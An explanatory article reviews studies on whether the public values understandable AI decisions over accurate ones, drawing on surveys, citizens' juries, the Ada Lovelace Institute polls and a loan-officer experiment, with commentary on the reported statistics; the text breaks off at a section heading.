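# What the public wants from AI explanations, and whether people can spot AI-made content: studies from the Center for Humans and Machines

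## What did these studies set out to measure?

The Center for Humans and Machines, a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, studies how people and intelligent machines affect each other. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, founded and directs it. Two lines of work by its researchers examine how the public responds to artificial intelligence. In one, researchers asked people how much it matters that someone can understand an AI's decisions, and whether they would give up some accuracy for that. In the other, researchers tested whether people could tell AI-written poems from human ones, and faked videos from genuine ones.

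In April 2019, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced the Center in *New Director* (2019). Rahwan was then moving from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had run a lab for four years. Nine days later, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues set out the approach behind much of the Center's work in *Machine behaviour* (2019). They proposed studying AI systems roughly as biologists study animals, by observing what the systems do where they operate. In *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that he had been wondering why his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, wasn't studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied algorithms.

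Rahwan and colleagues also had a practical reason for studying how algorithms behave. Companies keep much of the code and training data behind widely used algorithms secret, so outsiders often see only the inputs and outputs. Even published code may not be enough to predict what a system will do once it interacts with real users and other algorithms. They therefore wanted the new field to centre on randomised experiments and population statistics, the ordinary tools of behavioural science. They took their questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked what mechanism produces an animal's behaviour, how the behaviour develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. For a news-ranking algorithm, the equivalent questions are what triggers a given ranking, how the training data shaped it, why the platform keeps it and which earlier designs it developed from.

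*Concept 1*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the Center's approach, describes the second half of the field as the study of how humans perceive machines and how that perception shapes their expectations and their own behaviour. The surveys and the detection experiments belong to this half. The surveys fit loosely, because participants only read short descriptions of an AI system and never interacted with one. The poetry experiments fit better, because participants read actual output from GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019.

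### How far the work is the Center's own

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. This survey paper lists the Center as its first affiliation, but most of the research predates its lead author's arrival there. Anne-Marie Nussberger joined as a postdoctoral fellow in June 2021, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Nussberger, Anne-Marie*. Before that she was a doctoral student at Oxford, where Molly Crockett, the paper's last author, was one of her supervisors. The team collected data from April 2019 to August 2021, and only the final study, by far the largest with 1,344 people, ran after Nussberger had moved to Berlin. The co-authors worked at Columbia, Yale and Princeton, and a Yale committee gave ethics approval.

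*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020), the poetry study, was mainly a University of Amsterdam project. Köbis and Mossink both list that university as their affiliation, and Nils Köbis lists the Center as a second one. The European Research Council and an Amsterdam research programme funded the work. Köbis's curriculum vitae (2021) dates his move to the Center to September 2020 and connects the paper with a 2019 prize for Luca Mossink's master's thesis, so the project must have started well before he moved.

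The video study, *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021), is more clearly a Center paper. Köbis was working in Berlin by then and gave the institute's address for correspondence, although the University of Amsterdam also lists the paper among the publications of its school of economics. Köbis now holds a chair at the University of Duisburg-Essen and remains affiliated with the Center, according to Research Center Trust's *Prof. Dr. Nils Köbis*.

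None of these papers is among the seven "canonical papers" on the Center's home page, *Humans and Machines* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development). It is probably fairest to treat them as the work of particular researchers, some of whom brought their projects with them to the Center.

### Understanding an AI's decision, and what that might cost

Interpretability is how far a person can understand how an AI arrives at its decision. Nussberger and colleagues illustrate it with two ways of predicting a patient's health. One is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. With two inputs it looks like this:

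risk score = a + (b × age) + (c × body weight)

If b is 0.5, a patient who is ten years older than another of the same weight always scores five points higher. A doctor can explain that in a sentence, and a patient who thinks it unreasonable knows what to object to.

The other is a deep neural network that combines hundreds of variables in many layers of calculation, so the effect of each variable depends on the values of the others. An extra year of age may count heavily for one patient and hardly at all for another. Even the engineers who built the network may be unable to explain why a particular score is high, which is why researchers call such a system a black box.

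The team gave survey participants a plainer definition, telling them that an AI is "explainable" if someone can explain its decision in non-technical terms. Two of the studies used the word "understandable" instead. This definition requires an explanation that a layperson could follow, which is more demanding than requiring one that a specialist could work out given time and software. Accuracy, which was weighed against explainability, meant how often the AI's decisions are correct.

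By the time of the first survey, several groups were demanding interpretable AI. Some doctors had rejected AI systems because they had no insight into how the systems worked, and business executives had made the same complaint. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 established a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in AI decisions, without specifying how simple that logic has to be. Psychologists had also studied for decades why people want explanations. Explanations help people learn, predict what will happen next and feel some control over it. They also let people who are denied a job or loan check whether the procedure was fair.

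Nussberger and colleagues also link explanations to accountability, using an episode at Stanford in 2020. Covid-19 vaccines had gone to administrators ahead of frontline health workers, and officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Officials can thus blame an algorithm for being opaque even when it is simple, but this excuse is less likely to work on a public that expects explanations.

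Whether a model must be less accurate to be interpretable is a separate dispute. The argument for a trade-off is that simple models can miss how factors combine. For example, a drug might be dangerous only to older patients with weak kidneys. A formula that adds a fixed amount of risk for age and another for kidney function will misjudge many patients, because only the combination is dangerous. A neural network can learn this combination and thousands of others, and each may improve its predictions while making them harder to explain.

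Critics accept that this can happen but doubt that it happens often. If the inputs are few and well chosen, the extra combinations may add very little. People can also find and fix the errors in a model they can read, which may make it more accurate. Nussberger and colleagues cite one such critic, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead.

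Another doubtful assumption, which both camps tend to make, is that a linear formula is easy to understand and a neural network is not. Few people could say anything useful about a linear formula with 300 terms, while someone who has worked with a network for months might predict its answers rather well. If interpretability means what a person can understand, somebody has to test it on people rather than infer it from the type of model.

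Nussberger and colleagues hold that making an AI more interpretable sometimes makes it less accurate, but not always. To find out which of the two people care about more, they had to make participants choose, and they told them that in practice a more accurate AI is often less explainable. We can learn from the answers what people would want if the trade-off were real, but not whether a hospital, for example, would have to make it or could get both in one system.

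### Wanting explanations, trusting and relying

People who say that explanations matter are expressing an attitude, which doesn't establish that they will trust an AI that explains itself or that they will use it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, distinguishes several ideas that the word "trust" tends to cover. Trust, in the sense closest to everyday use, is a willingness to rely on something when the outcome is uncertain. Actual trustworthiness is whether a system deserves that trust, which depends on facts about the system, such as how reliably it performs. Reliance is what people do when they follow the AI's advice, change their minds because of it or let it make the decision.

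People's attitudes to AI explanations, their trust in an AI, their reliance on it and its actual trustworthiness can occur in almost any combination, so a survey question about one doesn't measure the other three. For example, a patient whose hospital uses an AI to make diagnoses may think it very important that somebody can explain its conclusions and still be willing to accept them without an explanation. The AI may be wrong far more often than she thinks. Or she may distrust it and accept the treatment anyway, because the next hospital is two hours away.

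Engineers can make a system more trustworthy, but as Everett and colleagues point out, they can't program trust. People judge trustworthiness from impressions, which may have little to do with how well the system works. The review gives the example of interpretability, where the evidence is mixed on whether people trust an AI more if they can understand it. Nussberger and colleagues had been more hopeful. They reasoned that if explanations work between humans and machines as they do between humans, interpretability will be necessary for trust. They cited an earlier experiment in which people avoided an AI joke recommender that seemed opaque, even when they knew it outperformed humans. Four years on, that looks like one of several conflicting results, and it would be a mistake to treat the surveys as predictions of whom or what people will trust.

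Trust is also hard to measure. Questionnaires often mix questions about whether a person trusts a system with questions about whether the system is reliable, so a single score can combine a feeling with a judgement of performance. Behaviour is a poor guide to trust too. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI but don't use it, and others who call AI untrustworthy but revise their moral judgements on its advice. Some philosophers would stop using the word "trust" for machines, because they think only a being with motives can be trusted and people merely rely on machines, as they rely on a chair. The review's reply is that psychologists have to study what people do, and people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not that makes philosophical sense.

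The review recommends calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system deserves, rather than as much trust as possible. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, reaches a similar view. People may neglect a useful AI because it is opaque, or rely too much on a deficient one.

### Asking people and paying them

Economists distinguish a stated preference, which is what people say they want, from a revealed preference, which is what they choose when the choice has real consequences. The two can differ simply because people risk nothing by saying that explanations are extremely important, while choosing an explainable AI over a better one might lead to a wrong diagnosis.

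Nussberger and colleagues knew this but measured attitudes anyway. They argued that the debate over interpretable AI had begun before many systems in use differed systematically in interpretability, so there were few real choices to observe. Lawmakers were already writing rules, and researchers could tell them what the public thought. The team hoped that a later study would observe real choices. If healthcare providers one day let patients choose between an algorithm that vastly outperforms doctors but that nobody can interpret and an interpretable one that is only slightly better than a doctor, researchers could record which one patients pick.

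Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, make a general case for this kind of research, drawing on their own surveys about how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects, so waiting for behavioural data can leave it too late to change much. They acknowledge that participants may be bad at imagining how they would react, that the real technology may differ from the one described, and that society may have changed by the time it arrives. Short written scenarios, the format of the Nussberger surveys, require participants to imagine a great deal. The third problem also applies fairly strongly to those surveys, because the team finished collecting its data more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

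Köbis and Mossink, by contrast, studied an existing system, GPT-2, which anyone could run and whose writing people could read. They started from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to work out which of two conversation partners is a machine. They searched the literature and found no version that paid judges for correct answers. When judges failed, then, it was hard to say whether they couldn't tell the difference or hadn't tried very hard. The poetry study offered €0.50 for a correct answer in order to separate these two explanations.

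Asking people which poem they prefer has no right answer, unlike asking which one a human wrote, so in their first experiment Köbis and Mossink made the judges' choices affect someone else's money. For one of the ten pairs that each judge read, the choice decided who received a €2 prize. The human writer got it if the judge chose the human poem, and another randomly chosen person got it if the judge chose GPT-2's. They included the second recipient so that judges wouldn't favour the human poem just to make sure somebody got the money. The stakes were low, since the judge's own pay didn't depend on the choice, but higher than with a rating scale. In their second experiment, they also asked people directly what they thought of algorithms that write creative text, and predicted that these stated opinions would correlate with the choices.

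## How much do people value explanations, and when do they give them up?

In five of the seven studies by Nussberger and colleagues, participants rated how important it was that an AI be explainable, without having to give anything up for it. In the other two, they could have more explainability only by accepting less accuracy. People rated explanations as fairly important, but when they had to choose, they mildly preferred accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high. The phrase "prioritize accuracy" in the paper's title can make this preference seem stronger than it was.

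The team numbered the studies by their place in the argument, so the dates jump around.

| Study | Date | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | April 2019 | 170, US | Rate 20 AI applications that either recommend or decide |
| 1B | January 2021 | 258, representative US sample | Rate applications that decide |
| 1C | January 2021 | 246, representative UK sample | Same as 1B |
| 2 | October 2019 | 84, US | Rate five applications, each with high or low stakes and scarcity |
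| 3A | May 2021 | 261, representative US sample | Rate the same five applications at four levels of accuracy |
| 3B | November 2019 | 112, US | Trade accuracy against explainability in all versions from Study 2 |
| 3C | August 2021 | 1,344, representative US sample | Same trade-off, with one version of each application per person |

### When explanations cost nothing

For Study 1A, the team collected descriptions of AI applications from newspapers, technical reports and scientific papers. Each participant read twenty of them and rated, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important), how important it was that the AI was explainable "even if it performs accurately". Half the participants read about systems that made recommendations, such as an AI that suggests a possible diagnosis to a doctor. The other half read about systems that decided on someone's behalf, so in the same example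 the AI made the diagnosis for the doctor.

People did not clearly want more explanation from an AI that decides alone. The median rating was 4 in both groups, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. But with only 170 people in the comparison, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The results are compatible with the odds of a higher rating being anywhere from 10% lower to 67% higher for an AI that decides.

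The application mattered far more. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Two authors then classified the applications by their stakes and by whether the AI allocated a scarce resource. Ratings were higher when the stakes were higher and when the resource was scarce.

It is difficult to say how much higher the odds are when stakes rise, because the reported figures appear to be mislabelled. Nussberger and colleagues list odds ratios of 2.15 for medium stakes and 3.18 for high stakes, each compared with low stakes, and 1.03 for high stakes compared with medium. If these were odds ratios, the last figure would be 3.18 divided by 2.15, or about 1.48. The printed 1.03 is instead 3.18 minus 2.15, which is the calculation for logarithms of odds. The 3.18 therefore can't be relied on to mean that the odds roughly tripled.

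Studies 1B and 1C give clearer evidence. The team recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and matched the sample to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. The question now used the word "understandable", and people answered on a continuous slider from 1 to 5. Nine people who didn't know the hypotheses classified the applications, agreeing 70% of the time on stakes and 84% on scarcity.

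The average rating was 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK. In both countries, high-stakes applications scored about one and a half points higher than low-stakes ones, a big gap on a five-point scale. Applications that allocated scarce resources scored just under 0.6 points higher than the rest. It's reassuring that a different word, a different answer format and a second country made so little difference, though the authors acknowledge their conclusions are limited to these two countries.

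I'd be more careful with the averages themselves.

A rating of 3 meant "moderately important", so 3.7 is about a third of the way from there to "extremely important". It's hard to know whether 3.7 is high for this kind of question, because participants were rating something desirable without having to give anything up for it, and they didn't rate other desirable properties, such as speed or low cost, on the same scale.

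Stakes and scarcity also tended to occur together. Almost every application that allocated a scarce resource had high stakes, and none had low stakes. For Study 2, the team therefore wrote its own scenarios, which varied the two separately. In one, an AI decides whether a citizen gets a vaccine during flu season. The flu is either mild or deadly, and the vaccine is either plentiful or very limited, which makes four versions. The other scenarios covered first responders in a hurricane, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on a flight. Each participant rated all four versions of all five scenarios.

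High stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. Neither effect depended noticeably on the other, so participants would on average rate an explanation about 1.3 points more important when the flu is deadly and vaccines are scarce than when the flu is mild and vaccines are plentiful. The pattern held in all five scenarios, which is decent evidence that stakes and scarcity each matter. However, the sample was small, and the team excluded 36 of the 120 recruits for failing the comprehension checks twice. Participants also saw every version of a scenario, which probably encouraged them to give different answers.

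Study 3A tested whether people want explanations mainly as protection against an inaccurate AI. For each scenario, participants used four sliders to rate how important it was that AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time be explainable. Ratings dropped only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average was at least 3.72 at every level. If people wanted explanations only to catch errors, the ratings should have dropped steeply, because a model that is right 60% of the time makes four times as many errors as one that is right 90% of the time. The instructions mentioned that participants could set all four sliders to the same position, which may have made flat answers a little more likely.

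### When explanations cost accuracy

In Study 3B, participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability. One end of a slider stood for an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other for one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The slider started in the middle, and participants moved it to the mix they preferred. A vaccine AI at the accurate end would presumably always pick the right people without anyone knowing how, while one at the explainable end would pick the wrong people using criteria everyone could understand.

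The team scored the middle as zero and the accurate side as negative. The average was −0.36 in Study 3B and −0.32 in Study 3C. These numbers mean little until we know how much the ratings varied. Psychologists often divide a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, and call the result Cohen's d. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a shortcut for comparing one set of scores with a fixed point, using the t-value from the statistical test and the number of scores:

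Study 3B: d = t / √n = 12.21 / √2,240 ≈ 0.26

Study 3C: d = t / √n = 19.00 / √6,720 ≈ 0.23

The average rating was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle. If the ratings followed a bell curve, which they may not, about 60% would fall on the accurate side and 40% on the explainable side. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium, though Lakens warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary and that small effects can have large consequences.

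The t-tests also make the averages look more certain than they are. Each person in Study 3B gave twenty ratings, and the test treats all 2,240 ratings as independent. But someone who leans towards explanations for vaccines will probably lean that way for hiring too, so twenty ratings from one person provide less information than one rating each from twenty people. In the worst case, each person would give the same rating every time, which would leave only 112 independent data points and reduce the t-value from 12.2 to about 2.7. In Study 3C, where each person gave five ratings, the same worst case would reduce it to about 8.5. Both results would still be statistically significant, so the lean towards accuracy is probably not due to chance, at least for these five scenarios.

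The preference for accuracy is surprisingly mild. An AI that is never right is useless, however well anyone can explain it, so people who took the slider's labels literally had good reason to move it far towards accuracy. Some may have read the labels more loosely. Others may have left the slider near the middle because they wanted a system that was reasonably good at both, not because they were indifferent.

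Nussberger and colleagues worry about a bias in the other direction. They told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer "mistakes", and they say this word may have inflated the value people placed on accuracy. They also acknowledge that their simplified definitions leave out distinctions that experts still debate. The concern about "mistakes" is reasonable but unproven. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, found that people's choices did not differ significantly whether the descriptions gave an accuracy rate or an error rate.

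High stakes and scarcity both pushed people further towards accuracy. In Study 3B, high stakes moved the average by 0.42 and scarcity by 0.30. With an overall average of −0.36, these shifts imply an average of about zero for the low-stakes, plentiful versions and about −0.7 for the high-stakes, scarce versions. If the vaccine scenario followed the average, people would leave the slider near the middle for a mild flu with plenty of vaccine, but move it about half a standard deviation towards accuracy for a deadly flu with too little vaccine.

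Participants in Study 3B saw all four versions of each scenario, so the differences were hard to miss. In Study 3C, each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity throughout, although the text still mentioned that, for example, the flu could be mild or deadly. Nussberger and colleagues report that the effect of stakes fell from d = 0.12 in Study 3B to 0.06 in Study 3C, and the effect of scarcity from 0.09 to 0.03 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.08). They call the effects in Study 3C "extremely small".

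That interval includes zero, yet the test of the same scarcity effect gave p = 0.008, which would normally rule zero out. The way the team calculated d may explain the mismatch. The printed values fit the shortcut above, which is meant for a single set of scores. Lakens's formula for comparing two groups gives a value about twice as large. It is more direct to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the ratings, about 1.4 in both studies. The effect of stakes is then 0.30 in Study 3B and 0.20 in Study 3C, and the effect of scarcity is 0.21 and 0.11. These are larger than the printed figures but still small, and they also shrink when people see only one version.

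In Study 3D, which appears only in the paper's supplement, the team went further and left out any mention that stakes or scarcity could vary. Stakes still had a significant effect, but scarcity no longer did (p = 0.136). People seem to respond to scarcity in this trade-off mainly when reminded that supply could have been different.

### Is it inconsistent to want both more?

High stakes made people rate explanations as more important, but also made people more willing to give them up. Nussberger and colleagues call these attitudes "capricious", though the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

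Most people choosing a surgeon would care more about a clear explanation before heart surgery than before the removal of a mole. They would also care more about the surgeon's skill, and skill would probably gain more importance than the explanation. If they had to choose, they might well pick the more skilled surgeon over the one who explains better for heart surgery, but not for the removal of a mole.

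The same reasoning works for vaccines. Let s stand for the stakes, and suppose that a person values the two properties as follows, with invented numbers:

value of explanation = 2 + s

value of accuracy = 2 + 3s

Going from a mild flu (s = 1) to a deadly one (s = 4) raises the value of explanation from 3 to 6 and the value of accuracy from 5 to 14. The value of explanation doubles, so this person would rate it higher in Study 2. But the value of accuracy nearly triples, so the same person has more reason to move the slider towards accuracy in Study 3B. Both responses follow from the same stable values, because the value of accuracy rises faster with the stakes than the value of explanation does. The same could hold for scarcity.

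Ratings and trade-off questions measure different things. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much people must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. A rating of 4 out of 5 for explainability doesn't show how many extra correct decisions would make up for losing it. Someone who rates explainability 4 could still give it up for a small gain in accuracy if they would rate accuracy 5.

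This account is only a possibility. The team didn't ask participants to rate the importance of accuracy by itself at low and high stakes, so there is no direct evidence that it rises faster. Other factors may contribute too. Nussberger and colleagues found tentative signs that people lean more towards accuracy when they think a decision requires a lot of human expertise, perhaps because they doubt they would understand the explanation anyway.

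The way the effects faded from Study 3B to Study 3D is better evidence that people's preferences are "capricious". If people had settled views on how scarcity should affect the choice, it shouldn't matter much whether the text mentioned that supply could vary. Nussberger and colleagues expect preferences to become more systematic and stable as people come across AI in more settings. But when surveyed, many participants were probably working out what they thought as they moved the slider.

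### Intellectual debt

Nussberger and colleagues are uneasy about what people chose. They borrow the term "intellectual debt" from *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (Zittrain, 2019), an essay by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain about the risks of AI that gets things right. In a longer version, *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022), he defines the debt as what we take on when we get "answers first, explanations later". Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, but scientists explained how it works only in 1995. People benefited from it for nearly a century before that, and Zittrain accepts that taking on such debt can be well worth it.

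One danger is that it's hard to predict when something will stop working if you don't know why it works. Zittrain describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photo of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, but Google's image recognition system classified it as guacamole with certainty. Or suppose an AI that allocates vaccines has learned from ordinary flu seasons to put the oldest people first, and then a strain arrives that is deadliest for young adults. Officials could see the problem in advance if they understood how the AI chooses, but otherwise they might discover it only from the death figures.

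Systems that each seem sensible alone can also go wrong together. In 2011, a biologist found a used book about flies on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller kept setting its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival kept setting its own at 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round of repricing raised the price by about 27%. The biologist could work out these simple rules from a few days of prices, but that would be much harder with two neural networks. Nussberger and colleagues give a medical example, in which a hospital might use one AI to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets a scarce treatment. An error in the diagnoses that nobody understands could then determine who is denied the treatment.

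Nussberger and colleagues warn that people were most willing to give up explanations where unforeseen consequences would do the most damage. Zittrain, similarly, worries little about an AI that invents pizza recipes and much more about one that makes health predictions. But Nussberger and colleagues go too far in concluding that participants "endorse the accrual of intellectual debt", because the AI that participants could choose on the slider was "completely accurate". An AI that is always right would also be right about a new strain of flu. The risk Zittrain describes is that a system performs well in testing and then fails in a situation that nobody tested. Participants were never asked how much accuracy they would give up to guard against that.

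## Does the preference for accuracy hold for other people and other ways of asking?

In February 2019, two months before the first of the seven surveys, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered much the same question. The 36 jurors, all members of the public, spent five days hearing from experts, questioning them and discussing the evidence before they voted. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jurors strongly preferred accuracy to explanations in healthcare, but not in recruitment or criminal justice.

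The organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants so that each jury of 18 roughly matched the English population, and paid each juror £500. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as automated systems improve.

For each of four uses of AI, they chose between the same three types of system. System A, an expert system, came with a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It was as accurate as an expert, and people could find out which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C used deep learning and was more accurate than an expert, but came with no explanation.

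| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

The healthcare votes fit the finding by Nussberger and colleagues that high stakes push people towards accuracy. The criminal justice vote fits less easily, because although a prediction that someone will reoffend can change that person's life, fewer jurors chose the most accurate system in that scenario than in any other.

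The jurors also disagreed with the survey participants about how much explanations matter in themselves. The participants rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high, but only 10 of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important to explain an automated decision about a stroke, compared with 26 for criminal justice.

### Stakes or the kind of decision?

Five days of discussion and the concrete descriptions of accuracy may each have made the jurors more willing to do without explanations, which could help explain why the healthcare votes were so lopsided. But neither can explain why the votes on healthcare and criminal justice differed so much, because the same people discussed all four scenarios and the accuracy levels were consistent across them.

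Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have affected the votes. In the healthcare scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker at the Stroke Association. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from rejected applicants or offenders, who would be subject to them.

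The jurors' own reasons suggest that the kind of decision mattered too. They felt that a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. One compared it to the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, though, can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there is a single best person for a job, which would make extra accuracy less valuable. In criminal justice, some distrusted the data. If past decisions were biased, an AI could reproduce them accurately and still be unfair.

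People can also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with getting the decision right. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people want from AI decisions, some participants saw an explanation as a sign of respect. Others wanted explanations in order to expose discrimination in hiring.

The two sets of results are compatible. Nussberger and colleagues raised the stakes within a scenario, for example by making the flu deadly, while the jurors compared different kinds of decision. Higher stakes could make people favour accuracy more in every field, even if they initially give explanations much more weight in criminal justice than in medicine.

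The recruitment result is the least reliable. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B, even though both juries heard the same evidence. People who discuss a question for days also influence each other, so the 36 votes amount to fewer than 36 independent opinions.

Hunsicker and colleagues offered a similar choice to 468 people online, mostly in the UK, without the discussion or the witnesses. Participants chose a system on behalf of an organisation that would use it. The most transparent system was right 75% of the time, the partly transparent one 85% and the opaque one 95%. Each participant saw one of four contexts: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting loan repayment or choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

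Participants again favored accuracy most in medicine, where the odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high as in hiring or lending and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the gap between medicine and the other contexts was much smaller than in the juries. For participants who saw error rates and didn't have to justify their choice, the fitted model implies that about 41% would choose the most accurate system in medicine and 27% in hiring. Across all four contexts, the average and spread of the choices imply that roughly a third of participants picked each system. Perhaps the jurors' discussions and witnesses strengthened an otherwise fairly weak preference. The medical scenario may also have mattered, since the juries considered stroke, which is more likely to kill than an eye disease.

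Showing people error rates instead of accuracy rates had no clear effect on which system they chose, although the team had expected error rates to lead people to favour the most accurate one. However, people who saw accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and rated its competence 0.17 points higher.

Preferences also varied with personality. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in AI nearly tripled the odds of choosing a more accurate system. (Hunsicker and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.15, but their coefficient of 1.07 gives 2.9.) People who enjoy exploring technology leaned towards transparency instead, presumably because they would use it.

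### Surveys that seem to disagree

National surveys in Britain appear to show the opposite of a preference for accuracy. In late 2022, 4,010 adults from a randomly recruited panel took part in the first wave of *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations. The survey told them that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI made a decision, then asked which of four statements best reflected their opinion:

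- 10% chose "Making the most accurate AI decision is more important than providing an explanation."
- 26% wanted an explanation "in some circumstances", even if that made the decision less accurate.
- 22% always wanted an explanation, even if that made "all AI decisions less accurate".
- 31% said that "humans, not computers, should always make the decisions" and be able to explain them.

The remaining 11% didn't know or preferred not to say. The institutes conclude that the public values explainability over accuracy, but the answer options make that hard to establish. Only one option favours accuracy, and it allows no exceptions. A juror who wanted system C for strokes and system A for criminal justice would have had to choose "in some circumstances", which the institutes count as a preference for explanations. People who want humans to make every decision have rejected the choice between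 AI systems. The question also doesn't specify how much less accurate an explainable system would be.

Still, more than twice as many people wanted an explanation in every case as wanted accuracy in every case. Explanations seem to appeal more when people have no particular patient or applicant in mind. In healthcare, however, jurors in the citizens' juries overwhelmingly put accuracy first, so the institutes' introduction is wrong to cite the juries as evidence that people put explainability first.

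In November 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked 3,513 people the same question in the second wave of its survey *How do people feel about AI?*. Accuracy was chosen by 8%, while 37% wanted humans to decide. The institute reports that 62% think an explanation should always accompany a decision, but this seems to include the 37%. If so, about 25% would accept an AI's decision as long as it came with an explanation.

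The institute sees little change since 2022. But counted the same way, the 2022 figure would have been 53%, so support for explanations or human decisions may have grown. Some of the difference could be because the two waves used different panels.

### Taking the prediction and leaving the explanation

Participants in these studies said what they wanted but didn't have to live with their choices. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026), an economist at Harvard Business School, observed whether people looked at explanations when real money depended on their decisions. His participants (2,512 people, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*) acted as loan officers for an American lender and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk.

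*Explanations on Mute*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. That gap alone doesn't prove that people avoid explanations, since a loan officer who only wants to know who will repay may have little use for an explanation after seeing the prediction.

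Better evidence comes from Chan, who paid some participants a bigger bonus if the borrower repaid and gave others no such stake. Those with the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation. This difference almost disappeared when the explanation contained no information on race or gender.

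Participants seemed not to want to find out that the AI was marking down women or non-white borrowers. Those who did find out were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable. Skipping the explanation let participants take the profit with less guilt.

In another experiment, Chan found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness isn't at issue. Participants were told that an AI had labelled a borrower high risk and that the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason for the label. Then they learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The explanation was now more useful, because if the AI had counted the gap against the borrower, its warning was probably mistaken. But the amount people would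 pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter guided participants through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

Participants who used the slider in the Nussberger surveys treated explanations and accuracy as competing goals. But a person who has information the AI lacks can use an explanation to catch the AI's mistakes. People who don't see this may give up explanations for too small a gain in accuracy.

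But Chan's participants were deciding about other people and had a financial reason not to look at explanations, whereas a rejected borrower has good reason to want one. So the results apply more to banks' employees than to their customers, and they don't show how much accuracy anyone would give up for an explanation.

### Explanations and trust

A bank may also choose which explanation its customers get. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank deliberately leaves out that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Everything it tells her is true, but the explanation may increase her trust in a system that discriminates against her.

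Bad explanations can reduce trust too. If an explanation is too complicated, or doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer, people may reject good advice. This may be one reason Everett and colleagues found such mixed evidence on whether explanations raise trust. Researchers who compare an explanation with none may be testing very different kinds of explanation.

More trust isn't always better, either. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade publication iStart, researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators review innovation proposals with AI recommendations. They found that people may make worse decisions when the AI explains its recommendation than when it doesn't. The AI persuaded evaluators to go against an expert panel and pass up promising ideas.

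### Speed, wrongful rejections and welfare claimants

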